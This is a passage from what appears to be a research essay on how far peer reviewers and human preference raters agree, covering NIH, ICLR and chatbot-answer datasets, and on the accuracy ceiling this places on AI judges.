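Larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500, though the coefficients they print imply a drop to about 0.30. They suspect publication bias, with small studies less likely to be published if they find poor agreement. They therefore regard studies that report high agreement as less credible. The mean reliability is 0.23 instead of 0.34 under a model that assumes one true reliability for all the studies and so gives large studies more weight.

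Bornmann and colleagues made a mistake when pooling the 44 coefficients, but it has little effect on the mean of 0.34. Nine of the coefficients were ordinary correlations between two reviewers' scores, which already estimate r1. Bornmann and colleagues treated them as square roots of a reliability, and so in effect squared them. Their own regression puts the mean of the other 35 coefficients at 0.34 too.

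The coefficients showed no reliable difference between disciplines, between full papers and abstracts, or between journals that hid the authors' names and journals that did not. Only seven of the coefficients came from the natural sciences, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference between fields. Still, nothing in the data suggests that computer scientists disagree more than reviewers in other fields.

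Some of this disagreement is deliberate. An editor may pair a specialist in the method with a generalist who knows the subject, and expect them to notice different things. Their scores will then correlate less than those of two specialists would, even if the pairing leads to better decisions by the journal.

### Mock panels and the effect of discussion

The lowest estimate comes from a simulation of grant review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers followed NIH's instructions and produced 83 ratings of 25 real applications. NIH had funded all 25, some only after a revision. The estimate of r1 was exactly zero, with a 95% interval reaching 0.14.

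The written critiques were no more consistent. Reviewers disagreed about the applications' strengths and weaknesses and about what rating a given number of weaknesses deserved. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Other writers have cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

At NIH, however, reviewers discuss applications before they settle on final scores, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. In the mock panels, discussion brought members of the same panel closer together but left different panels with different scores, according to Carnes and Pier's (2017) slides, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*. The slides measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for the reviewers' preliminary scores.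 After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

*Panel Discussion Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review for Medical Research Grant Proposals* (2012) tested discussion on a wider set of proposals. Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels, and both panels judged the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed with a kappa of 0.23. Averaging the scores that reviewers had given on their own also produced a kappa of 0.23. With so few proposals, the intervals are wide (0.08 to 0.39 with discussion and 0.00 to 0.46 without), so discussion may still have a modest benefit. But for a funder that wants more reliable scores, adding reviewers is a surer method than holding a meeting.

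### Range restriction among good proposals

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) object in *When zero may not be zero* that a reliability of zero among funded applications is weak evidence about peer review as a whole, because range restriction alone can bring reliability close to zero.

Suppose that on NIH's nine-point scale shared quality has a standard deviation of 1 point across all applications, and rater noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The variances are 1 and 1.96, so

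r1 = 1 / (1 + 1.96) = 0.34

Now take a group of applications whose quality is spread half as widely, with the noise unchanged. The standard deviation of shared quality is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, which gives

r1 = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.96) = 0.11

Halving the spread in quality among applications leaves two reviewers of the same application just as many points apart. But they then put a random pair of applications in the same order 54% of the time instead of 61%, and the accuracy ceiling for a judge scored against one reviewer falls from 70% to 61%. Halving the spread again would lower r1, the reliability of a single reviewer, to 0.03.

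Erosheva and colleagues analyzed the scores that reviewers gave 2,076 NIH applications, from the whole range of quality, before any discussion. They estimated r1 at 0.34 (interval 0.31 to 0.37) and the reliability of three reviewers' average at 0.61. For 72 applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences reviewed, r1 was 0.37. In both datasets, the estimate of r1 fell to practically zero when they kept less than about the top 70% of applications. They add that with two or three reviewers per application, the standard estimation method can return exactly zero even when the true value is higher.

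The objection is right in principle, but the demonstration exaggerates the effect. Erosheva and colleagues picked the best applications by their average scores and then calculated reliability from those same scores. Some applications reach the top group through lucky scores, so selecting on the average reduces the variation in averages much more than the variation in shared quality. In the normal model with an r1 of 0.34 and three reviewers, reusing the scores gives an estimated r1 of zero for the top half of the applications. If new reviewers scored the same half, r1 would be about 0.24.

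The 2018 simulation used new reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues place its 25 applications in roughly the top 18%. The normal model predicts an r1 of about 0.21 in that band if NIH had selected on the average of three reviewers, and about 0.10 if it had selected on shared quality without error. A study with 83 ratings of 25 applications would produce an estimate of zero about 5% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. Range restriction and chance could therefore together have produced the zero, but the mock reviews may also have been noisier than real ones.

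A larger simulation of grant review makes extra noise more plausible. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 applications, with at least 21 reviewers for each. NIH had rejected half of the applications in the version the reviewers saw. On the rating that matters most for funding, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. Both figures imply a single-reviewer reliability (r1) of about 0.08.

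Having so many reviewers per application removes the estimation problem. The applications also varied a fair amount in quality, with original NIH scores from 1.4 to 5.7 on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. The sample lacked the weakest applications, since NIH eventually funded revised versions of even the rejected ones it included, but this seems unlikely to explain a drop from 0.34 to 0.08.

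The simulation also differed from real review because Forscher and colleagues replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, so reviewers could not draw on what they knew of an applicant's reputation. Reviewers still agreed most about the investigator, where the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.29. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may count publications and grants, a shortcut that different people can apply in the same way whether or not it identifies good research. If NIH reviewers also recognise the applicants' names, some of their agreement may be about the applicants' reputations.

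Grant reviews at four Norwegian funders show range restriction outside the laboratory. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews on a seven-point scale. At the Foundation Dam, reviewers' scores were on average only 0.54 points from the application's mean, the smallest deviation of the four funders, yet Dam also had the lowest r1, at 0.18. The Norwegian Cancer Society had the highest r1, at 0.29, with an average deviation of 0.66 points.

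Combining these values of r1 with the overall spread of scores shows why. The standard deviation of rater noise was about 0.76 points at Dam and 0.94 at the Cancer Society, so Dam's reviewers were more precise. But the standard deviation of shared quality was only 0.36 points at Dam, against 0.60 at the Cancer Society. The spread in quality can also narrow at one institution over time. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that papers are bunching near the conference's cutoff.

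Reviewers' scores can therefore be close in points even when reliability is low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, an analysis of the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants, found very high agreement between reviewers and is sometimes cited as an exception to the general pattern. It measured how close reviewers' scores were and attributed the agreement partly to most of the proposals being very good. When most proposals are very good, close scores are little evidence that reviewers would rank them alike.

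The Norwegian data also count against two simple remedies for disagreement. Correcting for each reviewer's habitual severity or leniency would have reduced it by only about 1.5%. Reviewers whom the funders chose for their subject knowledge disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. Experts may find more to dispute in a proposal, or funders may send them the most difficult proposals.

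### Whether reviewers agree more about bad work

Cicchetti argued in 1991 that grant reviewers agree much more about which proposals are unworthy of support than about which have scientific value. He saw the same pattern at journals in broad fields, such as general medicine, but thought that referees in narrow specialties agreed more about what to accept.

Later figures seem to bear him out on grants. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable 81% to 82% of the time when it was poor, but only 33% to 35% of the time when it was among the best. A gap of this size can appear even if reviewers judge good and bad work equally well. If r1 is 0.34 and each reviewer considers a fifth of applications fundable, a second reviewer will agree with the first 35% of the time when the first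 calls an application fundable, and 84% of the time when the first calls it unfundable. The gap arises because most applications are below the line. For the same reason, a paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected was likely to be rejected by the other.

Erosheva and colleagues provide better evidence for Cicchetti's view by estimating reliability in subsets of the applications. Their estimates rose above zero once a subset included about the bottom 45% of applications, but subsets drawn from the top had to include about 70%. Selecting on the scores biases both estimates downwards, and in a symmetrical model it would bias them equally. So reviewers probably tell weak proposals apart better than strong ones, perhaps because proposals can be bad in more ways than they can be excellent.

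The Marie Curie scores appear to show the reverse, but scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ. *A retrospective analysis of the peer review of more than 75,000 Marie Curie proposals* sorted 50,727 of them by how far apart the three reviewers' scores were. Proposals averaged 85.1 out of 100 when all three scores were within 10 points, and 70.3 when every pair differed by more than 10. Reviewers can also give a weak proposal 40 and 65 and still agree that it should fail, while a three-point gap between strong proposals may decide which one is funded.

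### The range of r1 and the ceilings it implies

The table applies the conversion for normally distributed scores to the main estimates and includes the Austrian Science Fund. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings for the fund.

| Items and source | Single-rater reliability (r1) | Two reviewers agree on a random pair | Accuracy ceiling against one reviewer |
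|---|---|---|---|
| 150 US science proposals (Cicchetti) | 0.18 to 0.37 | 56% to 62% | 64% to 71% |
| Manuscripts from many journals (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.34 | 61% | 70% |
| 8,329 Austrian proposals (Mutz and colleagues) | 0.26 | 58% | 67% |
| Proposals to four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 | 56% to 59% | 64% to 68% |
| 2,076 NIH applications, full range (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 | 61% | 70% |
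| 48 NIH applications, mock review (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 53% | 59% |
| 25 funded NIH applications, mock review (Pier and colleagues) | 0 to 0.14 | 50% to 54% | 50% to 62% |

Agreement is sometimes higher. In an Australian trial that Bornmann and colleagues describe, a few paid experts each read every proposal in their subfield. Their average ratings of the researchers had a reliability of 0.88 with 4.3 readers, which implies an r1 of 0.63. Those ratings were of the applicants' records, not the proposals, so they support the suspicion that reviewers agree more easily about records.

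Reviewers of the Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994 also agreed fairly well. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, the best language model's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.33, which was 56% of the correlation between reviewers. This implies that the reviewers' scores correlated with each other at about 0.59, so a perfect judge's scores would correlate with even a single reviewer's at 0.77. Disagreement between the reviewers therefore explains little of the model's shortfall, although the model saw only titles and summaries.

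For real reviews of a wide range of work, the studies mostly support an r1 between about 0.2 and 0.4, with the NeurIPS estimate of 0.3 in the middle. This range gives an accuracy ceiling of 65% to 72% against one reviewer and 73% to 80% against the average of three. When a test contains only good work, r1 can easily be 0.1 or less, which lowers the ceiling against one reviewer to about 60%.

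## Five years of ratings at ICLR: why the ceiling moves, and why discussion does not raise it

Range restriction can affect a whole conference as well as a selected subset of proposals. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes reviewers' ratings of accepted and rejected papers. Arbuzov and colleagues used the first-round ratings from 2023 to 2027 to estimate how closely two reviewers of the same paper agree. Reviewers gave most of these ratings before authors replied. Agreement fell every year, and so did the ceiling on any judge's accuracy.

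### Estimating noise without a second committee

ICLR did not send papers to two committees, but it gives each paper three or four reviewers. Any two of them provide a small version of the NeurIPS experiment, as long as they score the paper independently. In the model, each paper has a quality s, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each reviewer forms a reading of it:

x = s + e

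The error e is drawn independently for each review and has variance v, so two readings of the same paper correlate at 1/(1 + v). The review form then turns x into one of a few ratings, depending on which thresholds it falls between.

Maximum likelihood then estimates v and the thresholds from the observed combinations of ratings. Many papers get the same rating from everyone if v is small, while a paper's ratings look like random draws from the conference's overall mix if v is very large. At ICLR 2027, 764 papers got the lowest rating from all three reviewers. Random draws would have produced 247 such papers, and the fitted model predicts 632. The model's shortfall suggests that reviewers agree more about the worst papers than about others, as they seem to in grant review.

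Arbuzov and colleagues simulated each year's conference using that year's fitted noise, rating scale and number of reviews. The simulated conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings, which is close to ICLR's actual acceptance rate in 2024 and 2025. A paper should be accepted if it is in the top 32% by shared quality, which may not be the same as true merit.

| ICLR | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
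|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 4,833 | 6,954 | 11,423 | 18,791 | 40,458 |
| Correlation between two readings | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Accepted papers that belong | 67.5% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.5% |
| Accepted papers that a rerun would accept again | 56.4% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Top-tenth papers rejected | 13% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 25% |

A perfect judge would accept exactly the papers that belong. Its list would therefore share 58.5% of its papers with the 2027 conference's list, while a second conference with fresh reviewers would share only 47.0%. The perfect judge's overlap is about 11 points higher in every year because its choices contain no noise. Even so, more than 40% of its choices would count as mistakes if they were scored against the 2027 list.

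On all accept-or-reject decisions in 2027, the perfect judge would match the conference 73% of the time and a second conference would match it 66% of the time. Rejecting every paper would match it 68% of the time, again about as often as a second conference would.

The drop in correlation from 0.27 to 0.19 lowers the accuracy ceiling for choosing between two random papers from 67% to 64% when accuracy is measured against one reviewer. Against the average of a paper's reviews, the ceiling falls further, from 77.5% to 72.5%, because papers also had fewer reviews in 2027. These figures don't account for the information lost by the rating scale.

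The last two years are less comparable with the others. After a security incident, ICLR restored the 2026 ratings to their state before discussion, and the 2027 ratings date from early in the discussion period. In 2023, the estimate of v fell from 2.73 to 2.22 within the first fifteen days, so the 2027 figure may understate the first-round noise. The overall increase in v is much larger than the sampling error, with a 95% interval of 2.52 to 2.99 in 2023 and 4.00 to 4.40 in 2027.

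### Papers that are harder to tell apart

The correlation could have fallen because reviewers disagreed more or because the papers differed less. ICLR kept the same scale and review form from 2023 to 2025, so rating points are comparable across those years. The variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. For recorded ratings, this gives

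2023: r1 = 0.73 / (0.73 + 2.27) = 0.24

2025: r1 = 0.49 / (0.49 + 2.05) = 0.19

Disagreement between reviewers fell slightly, which would have raised r1 to 0.26 if the papers had stayed as varied as in 2023. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgments did not fall. Careless reviewing is therefore a poor explanation for the decline in r1.

The change was at the top of the scale. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all ratings, and the share of papers averaging 6 or more fell from 21% to 13%. Ratings of 1 and 3 together stayed at about a third. In 2025, 59% of ratings were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the bar for acceptance.

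Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell whether the new submissions were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8. But if all reviewers had raised their bar for an 8 by the same amount, the fitted threshold would have moved and the noise estimate would have stayed the same. The noise estimate rose from 2.73 to 3.58, so a uniform rise in the bar cannot by itself explain the decline.

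The same thing can happen to a test of AI judges. If a developer keeps collecting preference labels on answers from the latest models, and those answers become more alike in quality, a perfect judge's accuracy will fall. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports this effect in expert comparisons of long AI-written answers. Agreement among the experts, and between experts and automatic evaluators, was low when the comparison included six systems, several of which were close in quality. It was much higher when the comparison included only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

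*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, shows how much the mix of pairs matters. Its AI judge agreed with people's preferences 46.7% of the time when its scores for the two slides were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. A test's designer could therefore keep the same judge and raters and get almost any accuracy between those figures by choosing the pairs. Comparing two judges' accuracies means little unless both were tested on the same pairs or equally hard ones.

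### Fewer reviews and a coarser scale in 2027

From 2026 to 2027, the share of accepted papers that belong fell by 5.4 points, more than in the previous three years combined. ICLR received more than twice as many papers in 2027 as in 2026. The average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1, and the rating scale went from six levels to four.

Arbuzov and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the simulated 2026 conference. Noisier readings accounted for only 0.7 points of the fall. Fewer reviews accounted for 2.5 to 3.1 points and the new scale for 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which change came first. The figure for fewer reviews is provisional because more reviews may have arrived after the ratings were collected.

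The coarse scale makes selection less accurate because it produces ties. Three ratings from 1 to 4 can have only ten different averages. In the simulation, 21% of papers had an average exactly at the cutoff, for example from two 2s and a 3, and the conference had to choose among them at random. With this scale, the conference would identify only 77.5% of the papers that should be accepted, even if reviewers made no errors.

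Better statistical methods cannot recover information that the review form did not collect. Ranking papers by the model's best estimate of quality, instead of by average rating, raised the share that belong only from 58.5% to 58.7%. Returning to 3.9 reviews per paper would raise the share to 60.8%, but would require about 33,000 more reviews, or roughly fifty working years at three hours per review.

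To test the effect of the scale on real ratings, Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, converted the ten-point ratings from ICLR 2021 to the four levels that the conference had used in 2020 and fitted a similar model to both versions. The estimated correlation between two readings fell from 0.376 to 0.345, a difference that could be chance. But the estimate was about two fifths less precise, so matching the original precision would take roughly 1.6 times as many papers. A coarse scale need not make reviewers' underlying opinions look less consistent, but it gives less evidence of what those opinions are.

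A preference label that records only which answer won has two levels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gave its annotators five options, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Ten of the annotators repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better", a distinction that a two-level label would not have recorded. Accuracy on those pairs is a poor guide to how well a judge would do on close ones.

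However, more levels do not always help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three grading scales and found that language models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

### Agreement after discussion

After the first reviews, ICLR authors can post a rebuttal, and reviewers can discuss the paper and change their ratings. Among the 2025 papers that remained under review until a decision, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings rose from 0.15 to 0.33. If that were a real gain in reliability, the accuracy ceiling against one reviewer would have risen from 63% to 69%.

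Reviewers raised 30% of these ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised half of the ratings more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews, but lowered only 5% of those at least 2.5 points above. If only the ratings at least 1.5 points below the others (about 18% of the total) had changed, the correlation would still have reached 0.29.

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, saved the first-round ratings before ICLR's website overwrote them. They found that the strongest predictors of whether a reviewer's score would change were that initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Disagreement between reviewers shrank by 48% for papers that ICLR chose for oral presentation in 2025, and hardly at all for rejected ones. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, also found that reviewers at a language-processing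 conference tended to move their scores towards those of other reviewers. But Kargaran and colleagues had no control group of reviewers who could not see the other reviews, so they could not separate conformity from persuasion.

Arbuzov and colleagues asked what would happen if scores moved this way without reviewers learning anything new. They fitted their model to the papers that reached a decision, simulated first-round ratings, and replaced each one with the final rating of a real review that had started from the same rating and at a similar distance from its paper's other reviews. The simulated changes therefore depended only on scores.

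In this replay of 2025, the correlation between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three fifths of the real gain. But selection got worse, with the share of papers in the top-scoring 32% that belonged there falling from 61.3% to 57.7%. About a third of the papers that moved into this group belonged there, compared with half of those they displaced. The replay of 2024 gave similar results.

Agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions because discussion breaks the assumption of independent noise. If reviewers of the same paper come to share some of their errors, then

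correlation within a panel = (variance of shared quality + variance of shared errors) / total variance

A judge that knows the paper but did not take part in the discussion can predict only the first part. The usual formula for the ceiling treats both parts as predictable.

The replay cannot show that real rebuttals make selection worse. A rebuttal may correct a reviewer's mistake, and several reviewers may respond to the same new evidence, which could explain some of the agreement the replay did not reproduce. The upward drift in scores is also weak evidence of conformity, because authors argue only for their own papers and a reviewer persuaded by a rebuttal will usually raise a score. According to figures cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, reviewers raised 27.0% of ratings when the author had replied and 2.7% when the author had not, although authors with hopeless scores may not bother to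 reply.

The replay probably also starts with too much noise, because it leaves out the quarter of papers that authors withdrew, mostly after low scores. Selecting papers by score exaggerates the drop in reliability.

The best direct evidence still comes from NeurIPS in 2021, where discussion barely changed the correlation between committees. If reviewers had mostly been correcting each other's mistakes, the two committees should have agreed more afterward.

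Final ratings can also hide a change in reliability over time. At ICLR they show no clear trend in noise from 2018 to 2025, even though first-round agreement fell from 2023 onwards. Huang, who used final ratings, also found no significant trend. When he checked his method against NeurIPS 2021, it predicted that two four-reviewer committees would disagree on 21.9% of papers. The real committees disagreed on 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers. Errors that reviewers came to share through discussion would explain the gap, but so would chance variation in area chairs' decisions, which his main model omits.

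The choice between initial and final ratings can change which AI model looks best. In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, Lu (2026) had four language models read reviews written before the rebuttal and predict the reviewers' scores. Three of the four predicted the post-rebuttal scores better than the initial ones, even though the initial scores were the ones given with the reviews they read. The model that best predicted the initial scores no longer led when the models were compared on the final scores.

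Labels for AI systems often go through a similar process. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 recordings of AI agents at work. On one question, their agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2% after they recalibrated, and they then settled every remaining disagreement in a meeting. Another pair might have settled the same cases differently, so the lack of disagreement in the final labels does not put the accuracy ceiling at 100%. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found low chance-corrected agreement even among the experts who adjudicate disputed labels of medical errors by AI.

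Labels that raters agree on after discussion can still be better than their first impressions. But to estimate the ceiling for these labels, a developer needs a second group to discuss and label the same items independently. It helps that the researchers in the agent study kept the labels from before discussion, though those can only be used to estimate the ceiling for individual judgments.

### Reviewers who share a language model

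First-round ratings are useful because reviewers have not yet influenced one another, but that independence weakens if they consult the same language models. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how often two reviews of a paper raise the same problem. He used a language model to list the problems in each review and match them, then divided the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. A third review added 6.12 new problems to the first two in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027, even though reviews listed slightly more problems in 2027.

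Gusev also ran a detector of machine-written text on the reviews. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of that paper. When a language model rewrote old human reviews in its own style but kept their content, overlap rose by less than one point, so similar wording explains little of the gap. But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used language models undetected. In 2027, ICLR also began asking reviewers for "critical weaknesses" on a new form, which may have steered them towards the same problems.

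*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that reviews by AI agents lack the variety of perspectives in human reviews. Another detector had labelled 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated.

If two reviewers take the same mistaken criticism from the same model, their errors correlate before any discussion. The ICLR estimate would count these correlated errors as shared quality, so the true correlation for 2027 could be lower than 0.19. Yet the correlation between readings did not rise in 2027 as the critiques converged. Reviewers can list the same problems and still weigh them differently. Language models may also add little to agreement on scores, since *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully machine-written reviews rated almost every paper 6 or 7, whatever its quality.

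*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, which found that letting reviewers use language models for limited purposes had no effect on scores. Papers averaged 3.31 under a ban on language models and 3.32 under the looser policy. If permitted use had made reviewers of the same paper share many more errors, the papers' average scores should have varied more, but their standard deviation was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the looser policy. The comparison is weak because both groups used language models widely. Under the ban, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had used one anyway, and a detector classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written, compared with 37.0% under the looser policy.

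## How often people agree about which chatbot answer is better

Published agreement rates for preference data range from about 56% to 82%. Much of that variation comes from how developers chose raters and which comparisons they counted, so a rate is hard to interpret without those details.

### The first datasets, 2020 to 2023

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) set the pattern for later projects. Contractors read a Reddit post and chose the better of two short summaries. They first trained on comparisons that the researchers had judged, and OpenAI kept the contractors who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Two contractors agreed 72% to 73% of the time, excluding comparisons where either was indifferent. The accuracy ceiling is therefore between 72% and 84%, according to the pairwise bound.

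Another of OpenAI's measurements narrows this range. On comparisons that several contractors had judged, one contractor agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three contractors did so 77% of the time. Let d be the lead of the more popular answer, so that a seven-to-three split has d = 0.4. Then, for any pair,

two raters agree with probability 1/2 + d²/2

one rater agrees with the majority of three others with probability 1/2 + (3d² − d⁴)/4

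If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, voting would not help and the majority would also score 72%. If every pair were equally contentious, the majority would score 78%. It actually scored 77%, which is close to the second case and implies a ceiling of 80% to 82% if researchers and contractors have similar tastes. A slightly smaller gain from voting would make that range much wider.

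OpenAI also tested its reward models on summaries of news articles. The larger one agreed with the contractors 66.5% of the time, while the contractors agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The model may still have room to improve, because that level of agreement between contractors means the ceiling on its agreement with them could be as high as 79%.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to its customers' prompts. It screened them partly for agreement with its researchers, but this apparently did not make them agree more with each other. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the screened contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. One group may have had harder answers to compare.

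*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites this figure as the agreement between annotators. A judge that voted like a random researcher would match a crowdworker 63% of the time, so the highest agreement a judge could reach with crowdworkers is at least 63%. The figure doesn't set an upper limit, because crowdworkers could agree perfectly among themselves and still disagree with the researchers.

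*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system that simulates human feedback with language models, reports that one crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. This too differs from agreement between two raters. By the second formula above, two crowdworkers would agree between 62% and 66% of the time, and the ceiling on a judge's agreement with one of them is 66% to 74%. The simulated judge agreed with the majority of three 65% of the time, about as often as a crowdworker did, but a perfect judge could have scored up to 83% against that majority.

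### How MT-Bench overstated its ceiling

The best-known comparison between people and an AI judge is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part, excluding ties, two people agreed 81% of the time, and the language model GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time.

Because a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, the paper's appendix sets the upper bound at the rate at which a person agrees with the majority of human voters. That rate was 90% on the first part and 91% on the second.

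These figures are too high, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. With two voters, both match the majority if they agree, and each gets half a point if they disagree, since there is no majority. The rate of matching the majority is therefore (1 + A)/2, where A is pairwise agreement. The same formula holds for three voters choosing between two answers. Agreement of 81% and 82% gives 90.5% and 91%, almost exactly what the paper reports, so the supposed ceiling is just pairwise agreement in another form. It is also higher than the upper limit of the pairwise bound unless everyone agrees. Zhu and colleagues' figure for graphic designs is inflated for the same reason. For MT-Bench, the bound gives a ceiling of 81% to 89% on the first part and 82% to 90% on the second.

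GPT-4's lead over people also depends on leaving out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time on both parts, while two people agreed 63% of the time on the first part and 67% on the second. The researchers counted a verdict as a tie if GPT-4 changed it when they swapped the order of the answers, so the 85% figure leaves out many of the pairs that were hard for it to judge.

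### Recent data with several raters per pair

Many early projects collected one label for most comparisons and measured agreement on a small sample. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual votes behind two larger datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five.

Quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. It behaves much like a correlation between two raters' preferences. Under the normal model, two raters who had to choose the better answer would agree on about 59% of MultiPref pairs and 63% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

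The HelpSteer2 figure is based on the difference between the helpfulness scores a rater gave the two answers separately. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) also had raters compare the answers directly, with no option for a tie, and kappa rose to 0.489. Raters still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of the cases where the two answers had equal helpfulness scores. Forcing a choice therefore seems to recover some real preferences that separate scores miss.

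They then kept only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Ratings selected for their similarity are bound to agree, so these values don't support the good reliability they claim. A fresh rater judging the same pairs would disagree with the published labels far more often than a kappa of 0.878 suggests.

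*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares preference ratings of text and audio, with about nine raters per item. Panel reliability was 0.738 for text and 0.806 for audio. The Spearman-Brown formula converts these to single-rater reliabilities of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio.

For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers and could call a tie. The researchers left out the person who agreed least with the others. Pairs of the remaining five gave the same verdict 56% of the time. With three possible verdicts, the upper limit on the ceiling becomes (1 + √(6A − 2))/3, where A is the agreement rate, so the ceiling is between 56% and 72%.

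In the table, "about" marks figures that come from a correlation or kappa through the normal model.

| Data | Raters | Ties and hard cases | Two raters agree | Ceiling against one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Contractors, trained and kept for agreeing with researchers | Indifferent answers left out | 72% to 73% | 72% to 84% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened contractors | Ties allowed, very unclear tasks skipped | 73% | 73% to 84% |
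| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened contractors | Ties allowed, very unclear tasks skipped | 77% | 77% to 87% |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2022 | Crowdworkers chosen for their writing, not their agreement | Weakest preferences left out of the dataset | 63%, researcher with crowdworker | At least 63% |
| MT-Bench, 2023 | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Ties left out | 81% to 82% | 81% to 90% |
| *AlpacaFarm*, 2023 | 16 of 34 crowdworkers, kept for agreeing with the researchers | Forced choice | 62% to 66% | 66% to 74% |
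| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues), 2025 | 189 crowdworkers, four per pair | All votes kept | About 59% | About 67% |
| HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues), 2025 | About 1,000 US crowdworkers, three to five per pair | All votes kept | About 63% | About 71% |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2025 | Three to five per pair | Forced choice, before filtering | About 66% | About 75% |
| Text in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, 2026 | About nine per item | Ratings, not choices | About 58% | About 66% |
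| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 2026 | Five, after leaving out a sixth | Ties kept as a third verdict | 56% | 56% to 72% |
| NeurIPS reviewers, 2021 | Researchers, about three per committee | All pairs of papers | About 60% | About 69% |

### Why agreement is often higher than in peer review

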